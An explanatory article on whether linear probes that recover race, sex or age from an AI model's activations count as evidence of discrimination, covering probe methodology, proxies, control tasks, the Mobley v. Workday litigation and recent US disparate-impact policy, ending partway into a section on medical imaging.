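# Internal Detection of Race, Sex and Age in AI Models as Evidence of Discrimination

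## What does it mean to find race, sex or age inside a model?

Employers, lenders and insurers use AI models to help decide whom to hire, whom to lend to and what to charge. In many countries, the law forbids them to base these decisions on certain protected attributes, including race, sex and age. They usually try to comply by leaving those attributes out of the model's input data. But researchers have found that they can often recover a person's race, sex or age from the numbers a model computes while processing that person's case, even though nobody supplied the attribute. This finding leaves open whether, or how, the model discriminates.

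Suppose a lender turns down a Black applicant for a personal loan, and the applicant sues. The lender answers that its model has never received anybody's race, which is probably true. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a US platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human involved, explains that such lenders may not collect this information, so anyone checking them has to estimate race from surnames and places of residence. The applicant's expert obtains white-box access to the model, which lets her examine its internal numbers as well as its inputs and outputs. She shows that she can use those internal numbers to predict applicants' race correctly far more often than by guessing.

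The lender and the expert can both be right, because the lender is describing what went into the model and the expert is describing what the model computed from it. Neither has yet addressed why the application failed.

### Activations and probes

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer combines them with the model's weights, the fixed values that training produced, and passes new lists to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) compares each layer's output to a snapshot in a stack that lets researchers follow an input through the network.

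Nobody decides in advance what any one of these numbers stands for, and no slot exists for age. If age shows up at all, it shows up as a pattern across many numbers that varies systematically with the age of the person in the input. Researchers call such a pattern an internal representation. (Plenty of credit models are not neural networks. A scorecard or a set of decision trees has no layers to look into, and there the expert can only study the input fields.)

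The standard tool for finding such a pattern is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from the activations. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used one for a task fairly close to the expert's in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They gave a language model hospital notes to summarise, left out the race field, and tested whether a probe could still recover the patient's race.

1. They labelled the inputs. Each patient's race came from the hospital's records, in five groups, and they drew equal numbers from every group: 20,000 cases for training and 2,500 for testing.
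2. They recorded the activations. For each case they saved one list of numbers from a late layer, either the list at the last token of the prompt or the average over all its tokens.
3. They trained a logistic classifier on the saved lists and the race labels. Training adjusts the classifier's own weights until its predictions fit the labels as well as they can. The language model stays as it was.
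4. They tested the probe on held-out cases, from patients who appear nowhere in the training data. Without this step a probe could succeed by memorising individuals.
5. They compared the result with chance. With five groups of equal size, blind guessing is right 20% of the time.

The probe was right about 23% of the time when given the last token and about 32% when given the average over all tokens.

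For an attribute with two groups, the whole probe fits on one line:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The expression w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any score z into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and training has given the probe w = (2, −1) and b = 0. An applicant with activations h = (1.5, 1) gets a score of 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. The probability that this applicant belongs to group A, according to the probe, is sigmoid(2), or about 0.88. A second applicant, with h = (0.5, 1.5), gets a score of −0.5 and a probability of about 0.38, so the probe places her in group B.

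Real probes differ from this one mainly in their number of weights. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked with a chatbot whose activations have 5,120 numbers per token, so each of their probes had 5,120 weights. They trained separate probes at every layer on 80% of their conversations and tested them on the remaining 20%. At the best layer, the probes were right 98% of the time for age (in four bands) and 94% for gender. However, the "users" were language models playing a role, with instructions to make the conversation reflect, for instance, that the user was male. The conversations therefore contained many cues. A loan file may contain fewer, so probes may be less accurate there.

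An attribute is usually called "decodable" if a probe can predict it better than chance. The term covers everything from 23% accuracy against a baseline of 20% to near-perfect recovery, so an expert who reports only that race is decodable leaves out most of what a court would want to know. The baseline also matters because, if 80% of a lender's applicants are white, a probe that always predicts "white" is right 80% of the time without detecting anything about race. For this reason, many researchers prefer the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level regardless of the size of each group. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier probes for gender, race and social class that reached an AUC of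 0.995.

Even the AUC depends on the test texts as well as the model. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an auditor who gets an AUC of 0.70 on a realistic set of texts, most of which mention no demographic attribute. On a hundred texts with sparser cues, she gets 0.55 with the same probe and model, which is indistinguishable from chance at that sample size. A lender's expert could choose the second set and truthfully report that he found nothing.

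Labels are a weak point that is easy to miss, because a probe learns to predict whatever labels the researcher supplies. If the lender holds no record of race and the expert estimates it from surname and address, her probe learns to predict the estimate. If the model also takes surname and address as inputs, the probe may be doing little more than repeating her calculation. In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a study of how language models represent race, the researchers trained a probe for "White" on indirect cues. It pointed strongly towards Russia and Eastern Europe because Russian was the most frequent language among the White patients in that dataset.

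Instead of training a probe, a researcher can average the activations for each group and take the difference between the averages. If the two applicants above were typical of their groups, the difference would be (1.5, 1) − (0.5, 1.5) = (1, −0.5), which points in the same direction as the probe's weights. The two methods are closely related in general. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear probe can do better than a constant guess only if the group averages differ. A researcher can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, and then check which patterns appear when the input concerns, say, a woman.

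### How an attribute gets in when nobody enters it

Redundant encoding, an idea older than today's language models, explains the expert's result. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called the lender's precaution "fairness through blindness" and explained that it fails because other facts about a person can carry the same information as the deleted attribute. A test on those facts is then equivalent, in practice, to a test on the attribute. In their example, a man's list of friends on a social network may still reveal his sexual orientation after that field is deleted. Redlining, or denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, works in the same way, with a postcode in place of race. Dwork and colleagues added that such encodings can do harm even when nobody recognises them.

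A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are associated. Proxies within a lender's own records may be weak. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to reconstruct sex from the other fields in 30,000 Taiwanese credit records. They reached an AUC of at most 0.65, partly by using age and marital status. They treat this as proof of hidden discrimination, which seems too strong, because the result shows only that the inputs contained a modest amount of information about sex.

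Large pretrained models bring in associations from outside the lender's files. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns insurers that pretraining on external data may make protected attributes easier to infer, and that the information a representation carries matters, not the names of the input fields. Cook and Kazinnik first found a "race" direction in a model's activations, using pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white". They then took a simulated mortgage application, removed the applicant's race, and added the name of either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. When the model processed the application, its activations lined up strongly with the race direction at the university's name and hardly anywhere else. The model could not have learned this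 association from mortgage data; it came from internet text.

Names are the most familiar cue. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) placed 470 first names in biographies that contained no other name or gendered pronoun, and found that the gender in a name's representation was correlated, though unevenly, with the occupation the model predicted. Dialect is also a cue, and *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which dialect alone led models to propose harsher criminal sentences and less prestigious jobs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) surveys audits that use such cues and reports that different cues for the same group change a model's answers in ways that only partly overlap.

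Demographic cues are harder to remove from ordinary prose than from a name field. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 versions of fictional résumés with the same declared language, varying only a passage about community work, activities and interests. They then asked nine models directly, without using a probe, to name the candidate's ethnic background. The models gave the intended answer 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were blatant, and right between 8.6% and 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the cues were faintest. The pattern does not hold for every attribute. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) tested German résumés generated by language models and found that gender could still be recovered after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, while ethnicity was only weakly recoverable.

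Images have no field for race, sex or age that could be deleted. A network receives a chest X-ray or a photograph with every shape and texture in it. He et al. found that the activations a hospital shares for diagnosing chest X-rays can also reveal other information, such as whether the patient has a chest tube.

A probe that seems to find a user's race may instead be detecting a stereotype. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on introductions in which simulated users either stated their group or gave no such information. They then ran the probes on conversations in which the user did not state a group but mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people stereotypically associate with one. With stereotypically Asian items, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 model classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, against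 7.4% with neutral items. When the researchers asked the models directly about the user's demographics, the answers named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, so asking a model is no substitute for probing it. But the simulated users had no actual race, so the probe was detecting a stereotype based on details such as a liking for miso soup. In a real case, that stereotype may or may not match the applicant's actual race.

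### Decodable, used, unequal in outcome

Three claims are easily confused, though each can be true without the others. The first is that the attribute is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the model's activations. The second is that the model uses the attribute, meaning that the attribute, or the model's representation of it, causally influences the decision. The third is that outcomes differ between groups, for example that a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants.

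The two-number example shows how a probe can decode information that the model's score doesn't use. Suppose the lender's model computes its lending score by adding the first activation to twice the second. The applicant with activations (1.5, 1) gets 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, and the applicant with (0.5, 1.5) gets 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. The probe could tell these two people apart, but the last step of the computation cancels out the difference it relied on. If the score is instead the first activation alone, the applicants get 1.5 and 0.5, so the difference affects the score. Even then, the arithmetic doesn't show whether the first activation matters because it carries group membership or because it carries something else that differs between the groups, such as existing debts. Finding out requires an intervention, such as erasing the pattern and observing what changes.

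Something like the first case seems to occur in practice. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, requested workplace documents with instructions to sign off with a typically male or female name. A probe identified the gender of the name 71.7% of the time (chance was 50%), but the name had no significant effect on the complexity of the generated text. A probe could also tell whether the request used more or fewer phrases such as "maybe" and "isn't it?" 98.8% of the time, and this difference in wording did change the output. The comparison is imperfect because the probes ran on a small Llama model and the test of names apparently ran on GPT-4.

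Chen and Xiao's résumé test supports the same conclusion. The models could usually identify a candidate's background, yet the scores they gave minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. This result also calls for caution, because most of the models shortlisted every candidate, which limits how much discrimination the test could reveal.

Outcomes can be unequal even if a model does not represent race. A lender that looks only at income, for example, will turn down more people from the poorer group. A model can also use race and still produce equal outcomes, since it could mark some Black applicants down and others up by the same amount. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found almost no difference between two racial groups in a Gemma model's mortgage approvals, although tests on that model's activations make this result harder to interpret.

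After the expert's probe, the lender in the lawsuit can no longer argue that its model could not have acted on race because it lacked the information, but it can still argue that the model did not act on that information.

US law has one theory of discrimination that concerns the use of a protected attribute and another that concerns outcomes. Disparate treatment, usually described as intentional discrimination, means that a decision-maker treated someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. Claimants have to prove more than these short definitions suggest, but being able to decode a protected attribute from a model's internals does not by itself satisfy even the definitions.

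## What must a claimant prove against an algorithm in the United States?

A claimant may rely on disparate treatment, disparate impact or both. Derek Mobley relied on both. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, a human-resources company, and been rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. His federal claims rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (race and sex, among other attributes), Section 1981 (an 1866 law on race and contracts), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, or ADEA (workers aged 40 and over), and the Americans with Disabilities Act, or ADA.

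Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed the disparate impact claims against Workday to go ahead and dismissed the claims that the company had intentionally discriminated by race and age. The ruling does not settle what Workday's software does, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim.

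### Acting "because of" race, sex or age

Title VII forbids employers from refusing to hire someone "because of" their race or sex, and the ADEA uses the same words for age. In a disparate treatment claim, courts read those words to require proof that the attribute contributed to the decision (causation) and that someone meant it to (intent).

Direct evidence, such as an email telling recruiters to skip older applicants, proves intentional discrimination without any inference, but few claimants find it. With circumstantial evidence, the jury has to infer intent. The Supreme Court held in Desert Palace v. Costa (2003) that a Title VII claimant does not need direct evidence to argue that sex helped motivate a decision. A probe result is circumstantial evidence that requires an unusually large inference. The jury would have to infer that the model used the race it could detect, and then that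 some person intended this.

Many cases based on circumstantial evidence follow three steps from McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973). First, the claimant must make a basic case. In the version Judge Lin applied, the claimant must show that he belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and suffered an adverse decision, and that similar people outside the group fared better or other circumstances suggest discrimination. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for the decision, but need not prove it was the real one. Finally, the claimant must prove that the reason is a pretext for discrimination.

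These steps work better against a manager who may be lying about his reasons than against software. If an employer answers that the applicant scored 61 and the cutoff was 70, that is probably true, and the dispute is then about what lowered the score.

How much the attribute must have contributed to the decision depends on the statute. Since 1991, a Title VII claimant has had to show only that race or sex was a motivating factor, even if there were others. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, a court can still declare the violation and award legal fees, but it cannot award damages or a job. The ADEA is stricter. In Gross v. FBL Financial Services (2009), the Supreme Court held that age must be a but-for cause, meaning that the employer would have decided differently without it, though age need not be the only cause. The Court applied the but-for test to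 Section 1981 in 2020.

Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more, and its software takes 5 points off older applicants because of their age. An applicant who scored 67 would otherwise have scored 72, so age is a but-for cause of his rejection. An applicant who scored 55 would otherwise have scored 60. Age counted against her too, but she fails the ADEA's but-for test because she would have been rejected anyway. If the software had deducted the points for sex instead, she could have won limited remedies under Title VII's motivating-factor rule. An expert can in principle rerun the software's decision to obtain these numbers, which is not possible with a manager's decision. The numbers are enough to establish causation, but the claimant needs other evidence to prove intent.

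The leading test of intent comes from a constitutional case, Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil service jobs at a time when more than 98% of its veterans were men. The legislators almost certainly foresaw that this would disadvantage women. The Supreme Court still upheld the law, because a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course of action at least partly because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of that harm.

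Mobley's intent claim failed for essentially this reason. Judge Lin found no alleged fact suggesting that Workday wanted to reject applicants who were Black or over 40. Mobley argued that Workday knew of its tools' discriminatory effects, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind her, had held that awareness of such effects is not enough to show intent. She did not hold that software cannot discriminate intentionally. She also rejected Workday's argument that Mobley never disclosed his race or age. He had alleged that such tools can infer race from a postcode, a college or membership of a group, and he had entered his Morehouse degree and his graduation year, 1995. She found it plausible that the tools "could perceive" that he was Black and over 40.

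A probe would therefore have strengthened the part of Mobley's case that Judge Lin accepted without one. Cook and Kazinnik's experiment with university names would also be useful for that part. Neither would have shown that Workday intended to discriminate. Judge Lin allowed Mobley to ask to restore his claim of intentional discrimination if discovery, the stage at which parties must hand over evidence, reveals such intent.

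### Whose intent counts when software decides?

An employer that buys screening software may not know how it works, and the developers who trained it do not know the applicant. At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor knows this, but its customers do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could accuse an employer of intentional discrimination unless it knew what the tool was doing, so if the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable.

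Judge Lin held that Workday could be sued as an agent of its customers. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the customers had allegedly delegated to Workday the traditional job of rejecting candidates. She saw no legal difference between delegating that job to software and delegating it to a person. A company that merely makes spreadsheets is not an agent, even if an employer uses one to filter out everybody over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday is an employment agency, because he had not plausibly alleged that it finds candidates for employers.

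Agency law solves the claimant's problem when someone at the vendor has a discriminatory purpose, but it helps much less when nobody does. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose model learns to predict default from proxies for race, such as the shops and banks that applicants use, although no person ever considered race. The paper concludes that a test of discriminatory intent becomes "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI, partly because people cannot explain complex systems in terms that support an inference about anyone's intentions.

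That goes a little too far, because intent in this area of law does not always mean ill will. In Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), an employer required women to pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found a violation of Title VII although the employer had an actuarial reason and no evident hostility to women. It was enough that the employer had a rule that depended on sex. (Whether a pattern that a model learned for itself could count as such a rule is a separate dispute.)

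Deliberately using a proxy also counts as intentional discrimination. In *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, argues for a narrow reading of the ban on discrimination in lending. Yet it accepts that a creditor discriminates intentionally if he picks a neutral characteristic because he believes it correlates with a protected one. Correlation alone is not enough. In Hazen Paper v. Biggins (1993), a company allegedly fired a 62-year-old shortly before he qualified for a pension. The Supreme Court held that acting on years of service is not the same as acting on age, even though older workers tend to have served longer.

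A model that finds a proxy on its own falls between these two situations, because nobody chose the proxy, either for its link with race or for some other reason. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the protected characteristic must be "a conscious factor in the creditor's decision", so a lender that did not know what its model had learned would have a strong defence.

Feeney protects someone who foresees an unequal outcome and goes ahead for other reasons. It is harder to extend that protection to a lender that keeps using a model after reading a report showing that the model marks people down for being Black, because the lender then knows about the treatment as well as the outcome. Judge Lin did not have to consider that situation, and lawyers could argue it either way. If such knowledge weakens the defence, lenders have an uncomfortable incentive not to look inside their models.

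### Why disparate impact needs no look inside the model

Disparate impact avoids most of these difficulties. It goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), in which the company required job applicants to have a high-school diploma or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court held that the company had violated Title VII, even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

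The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three statutory steps:

1. The claimant proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer proves that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

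None of the three steps requires looking inside the model, though access to its weights might help the claimant find a better alternative. Suppose a screening tool passes 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants. The Black pass rate is 75% of the white one, below the 80% that federal guidelines have used as a warning line since 1978. To justify the tool, the employer can compare people's scores with their later performance at work. To propose an alternative, the claimant can run another model on the same applications and compare the results. She may still be able to complete the first step if the tool is opaque, because Title VII lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if she shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

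Mobley had no pass rates and no access to the software, so he relied on his own rejections. One came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that no human had read the application. Workday objected that its tools vary from one customer to the next, but Judge Lin found that more than 100 rejections across many industries made it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory component. That is enough to begin a case, but to win, Mobley will eventually need the comparison between groups, because one man's rejections cannot show how a tool treats Black applicants in general.

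In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally approved a nationwide collective action for age discrimination, which allows people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 to join. They all allege disparate impact, so none of them has to prove that anyone at Workday intended to discriminate.

In June 2026 she let another kind of claim proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday's software filters people out using "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. The ADA defines discrimination to include selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people, so a claimant can challenge the employment gap as a criterion without proving that the software inferred a disability from it. Workday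 replied that its technology looks only at qualifications and not at protected traits. The loan company made the same defence, but here it does not quite answer the allegation, because an employment gap is not a protected trait either.

Neither the June ruling nor the 2024 ruling settled the facts. Judge Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

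### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Claimants may still have reason to study a model's internals, even though disparate impact is much easier to prove, because the federal government has spent the past year and a half trying to get rid of that theory. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". As Banks and colleagues recount, it also directs them to reconsider pending cases and to explore whether federal law overrides state protections. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory.

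The effect is most complete for programmes that receive federal money, which are covered by Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Private claimants have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since the Supreme Court's decision in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), so only agencies could enforce their disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department repealed its rule in December 2025. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

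In employment, the executive branch cannot repeal disparate-impact liability, because it is in the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel instead reinterpreted the statute in an opinion of June 9, 2026. The Office argued that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to balance their workforces by race. It also argued that Title VII prohibits only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under that reading, tests and other selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A screening model that predicts performance even modestly well would probably meet that standard.

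This is hard to reconcile with Griggs, where the Supreme Court imposed liability despite a finding of no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced one of its tests on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair account of the history, but the Court wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motivation behind them.

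Louisiana v. Callais (2026) gives the Office better support. The Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only when circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, even though Congress had amended the section to cover discriminatory results. If the Court reads Title VII the same way, claimants will need evidence that points towards intent even in a disparate impact case. Evidence that a model used race could then matter in both disparate treatment and disparate impact cases.

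For now, the opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private and state-law claims. The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, including the 80% line. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review, but the EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December.

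Claimants have the most to lose in lending. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in its June 12 opinion that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination. Its argument is mainly textual. Title VII and the ADEA forbid employers to "otherwise adversely affect" people because of a protected attribute, and the Supreme Court has read that phrase as referring to consequences. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no equivalent phrase. In 2018 the Office informally advised that the opposite reading was reasonable, but it was then applying a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since abandoned. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, has gone further and declared that it exceeded its powers when it brought disparate impact claims. Some lower courts have allowed such claims, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act permits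 them.

The Black applicant for a personal loan would have to sue under this Act or under Section 1981. Section 1981 always requires proof of intent, but she could still plead disparate impact under the Act and hope that the court disagrees with the Office. If the court agrees with the Office, a gap in approval rates will help her only as circumstantial evidence of intent, and she will need to show why the model turned her down.

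A mortgage applicant is better placed because the Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Supreme Court confirmed in Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015) that the Act allows disparate impact claims. HUD, the federal housing department, set out a test for such claims in a 2013 regulation, but in January 2026 it proposed to rescind its disparate impact rules (HUD, 2026). Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then decide without HUD's guidance when a claim is viable. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

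For private claimants, the position under federal law is as follows.

| Field | Source of the disparate impact claim | Can a private claimant bring it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment: race, sex | Griggs (1971); text of Title VII since 1991 | Yes |
| Employment: age | Smith v. City of Jackson (2005) | Yes for employees; courts disagree about job applicants |
| Employment: disability | Text of the ADA | Yes |
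| Housing, including mortgages | Inclusive Communities (2015) | Yes |
| Other credit | Lower-court rulings | Disputed |
| Federally funded programmes | Agency rules under Title VI | No, since 2001 |

The disagreement about age matters to Mobley because he was an applicant, not an employee. Two federal appeals courts have ruled against applicants in his position, but Judge Lin sided with applicants in a 2024 footnote.

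A right to sue is also less useful when no agency helps to enforce it, because few applicants can afford to analyse a vendor's software. States may provide some of that help. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), fourteen state attorneys general promised in guidance issued in September to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights law in lending, housing and employment.

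California law may also protect applicants in other states. Workday argued that the state's anti-discrimination laws do not apply when it screens people who live elsewhere for jobs outside California. Judge Lin disagreed in her June 2026 ruling, Claims Journal reported, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. If her view survives an appeal, an applicant in a state with weaker protections could use California law, which recognises disparate impact in employment, against a vendor that runs its screening from California.

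## Does a successful probe show that the model used the attribute?

No, a successful probe shows only that information about the attribute is present at one point in the computation. Whether that information affects the decision depends on what the rest of the model does with it, which the probe does not measure.

Suppose a lender's model reduces each applicant to two activations. The first, q, measures how well qualified she is for the loan. The second, g, is +1 if she is white and −1 if she is Black. One version of the model computes its lending score as 3q, and another computes it as 3q + 0.5g. Both approve anyone who scores at least 6.

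A probe identifies every applicant's group in both versions, since it only has to read the second number. Now take a white applicant and a Black applicant who both have q = 2. The 3q version gives each of them 6 and approves both. The other version gives the white applicant 6.5 and the Black applicant 5.5, so it turns the Black applicant down because of g. The expert cannot tell the versions apart by improving her probe. A probe takes the activations as its input, and those are identical in both versions. The only difference is the weight that the last step gives to g, which is 0 in one version and 0.5 in the other. (With two activations, she could simply look at the weights. In a large network, thousands of activations pass through many more layers, and no single weight settles the matter.)

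Qualifications may also differ between the groups. Suppose equal numbers of white applicants have a q of 1, 2 and 3, and equal numbers of Black applicants have a q of 0, 1 and 2. The 3q version approves two thirds of white applicants and one third of Black applicants. That gap might support a disparate impact claim, but the model has not used g, and the gap would be the same if g did not exist. A probe given only q can still classify two thirds of applicants correctly by predicting "white" whenever q is 2 or more, compared with 50% by chance.

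So a probe can succeed on a model that computes only q, a measure of qualification. (The probe also can't show whether q is a fair measure.) The same will happen with any model whose average scores differ between groups, because the score then carries some information about group membership. An applicant who already knows that approval rates differ should expect a positive result and learns little from it.

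### What researchers learned from probing for grammar

The researchers who worked out these limits were mostly studying grammar. In the late 2010s, researchers commonly trained a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether, say, a word was a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeded, they concluded that the model had learned parts of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether such a probe detects something in the model or just learns the task on its own.

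Hewitt and Liang tested this with a "control task". They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict the labels from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. A probe with a hidden layer was right 97.3% of the time on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on parts of speech but only 71.2% on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's two results its selectivity. It was 4.5 percentage points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26 for the linear probe.

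An expert who reports that her probe is 97% accurate should also report how accurate the same kind of probe is on meaningless labels. For loan applicants, she could randomly assign each surname or postcode to an invented group, train a second probe to predict the group, and measure how often it is right.

Later papers found problems with this check. *Pareto Probing* (2020) showed that researchers can game a probe's accuracy or its simplicity if they don't account for the trade-off between them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based method that scored about 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Researchers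 still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, recommends selectivity for interpreting high accuracy.

Even a perfectly selective probe would establish only that the information is in the activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether activations contain only information that helps the model do its task. In one experiment, a model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only training examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. A probe for tense was right 82.8% of the time on this model and 82.9% on a model trained on equally many ordinary examples, with chance at 50%.

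Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations that the models started with. When the researchers replaced these with random numbers, accuracy fell to about 63% for both models. That is still above chance, so the models picked up some of the information without pretraining. In another experiment, the researchers used artificial strings of letters and inserted the letter "c" into half of them at random. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller models retained less of this irrelevant information. Pretraining and model size therefore both give a lender that builds on a large pretrained model reason to expect a positive probe for race, whether or not its model uses race.

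The tense experiment shows that tense was useless for the training task, which is not quite the same as showing that the finished model ignored it. A model trained without the present tense has no opportunity to learn to ignore the difference between tenses.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues came closer to measuring use by removing a grammatical property from the last-layer activations of BERT, a Google language model, and checking whether the model could still predict words. Erasure has its own complications as a test of use. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases 85% of the time, against 59% for always giving the most common answer. But erasing that property left word-prediction accuracy at 94% and barely changed the probabilities the model assigned to different words. A probe identified parts of speech 92% of the time, and erasing them cut word-prediction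 accuracy from 94% to 62%. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen directions cut it only to 90%, so altering the activations does not by itself explain the larger drop.

Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with importance to the model. With only six properties, though, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. The result for phrases also applies only to the layer and kind of input tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word that the model had to predict, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries did reduce accuracy, by about 1 point. Similarly, an expert who finds that a model does not use race at one layer, or on one kind of input, should be careful about generalising to others.

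### Race, sex and age in medical images

The best-known example of a model unexpectedly detecting a protected attribute comes from radiology. In *Reading Race* (often cited under the name of a co-author, Gichoya), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The networks reached AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, although radiologists cannot normally tell race from such images. Obvious explanations such as body mass index and recorded diseases did not account for this, since they predicted race with AUCs of at most 0.55 and 0.61 respectively.

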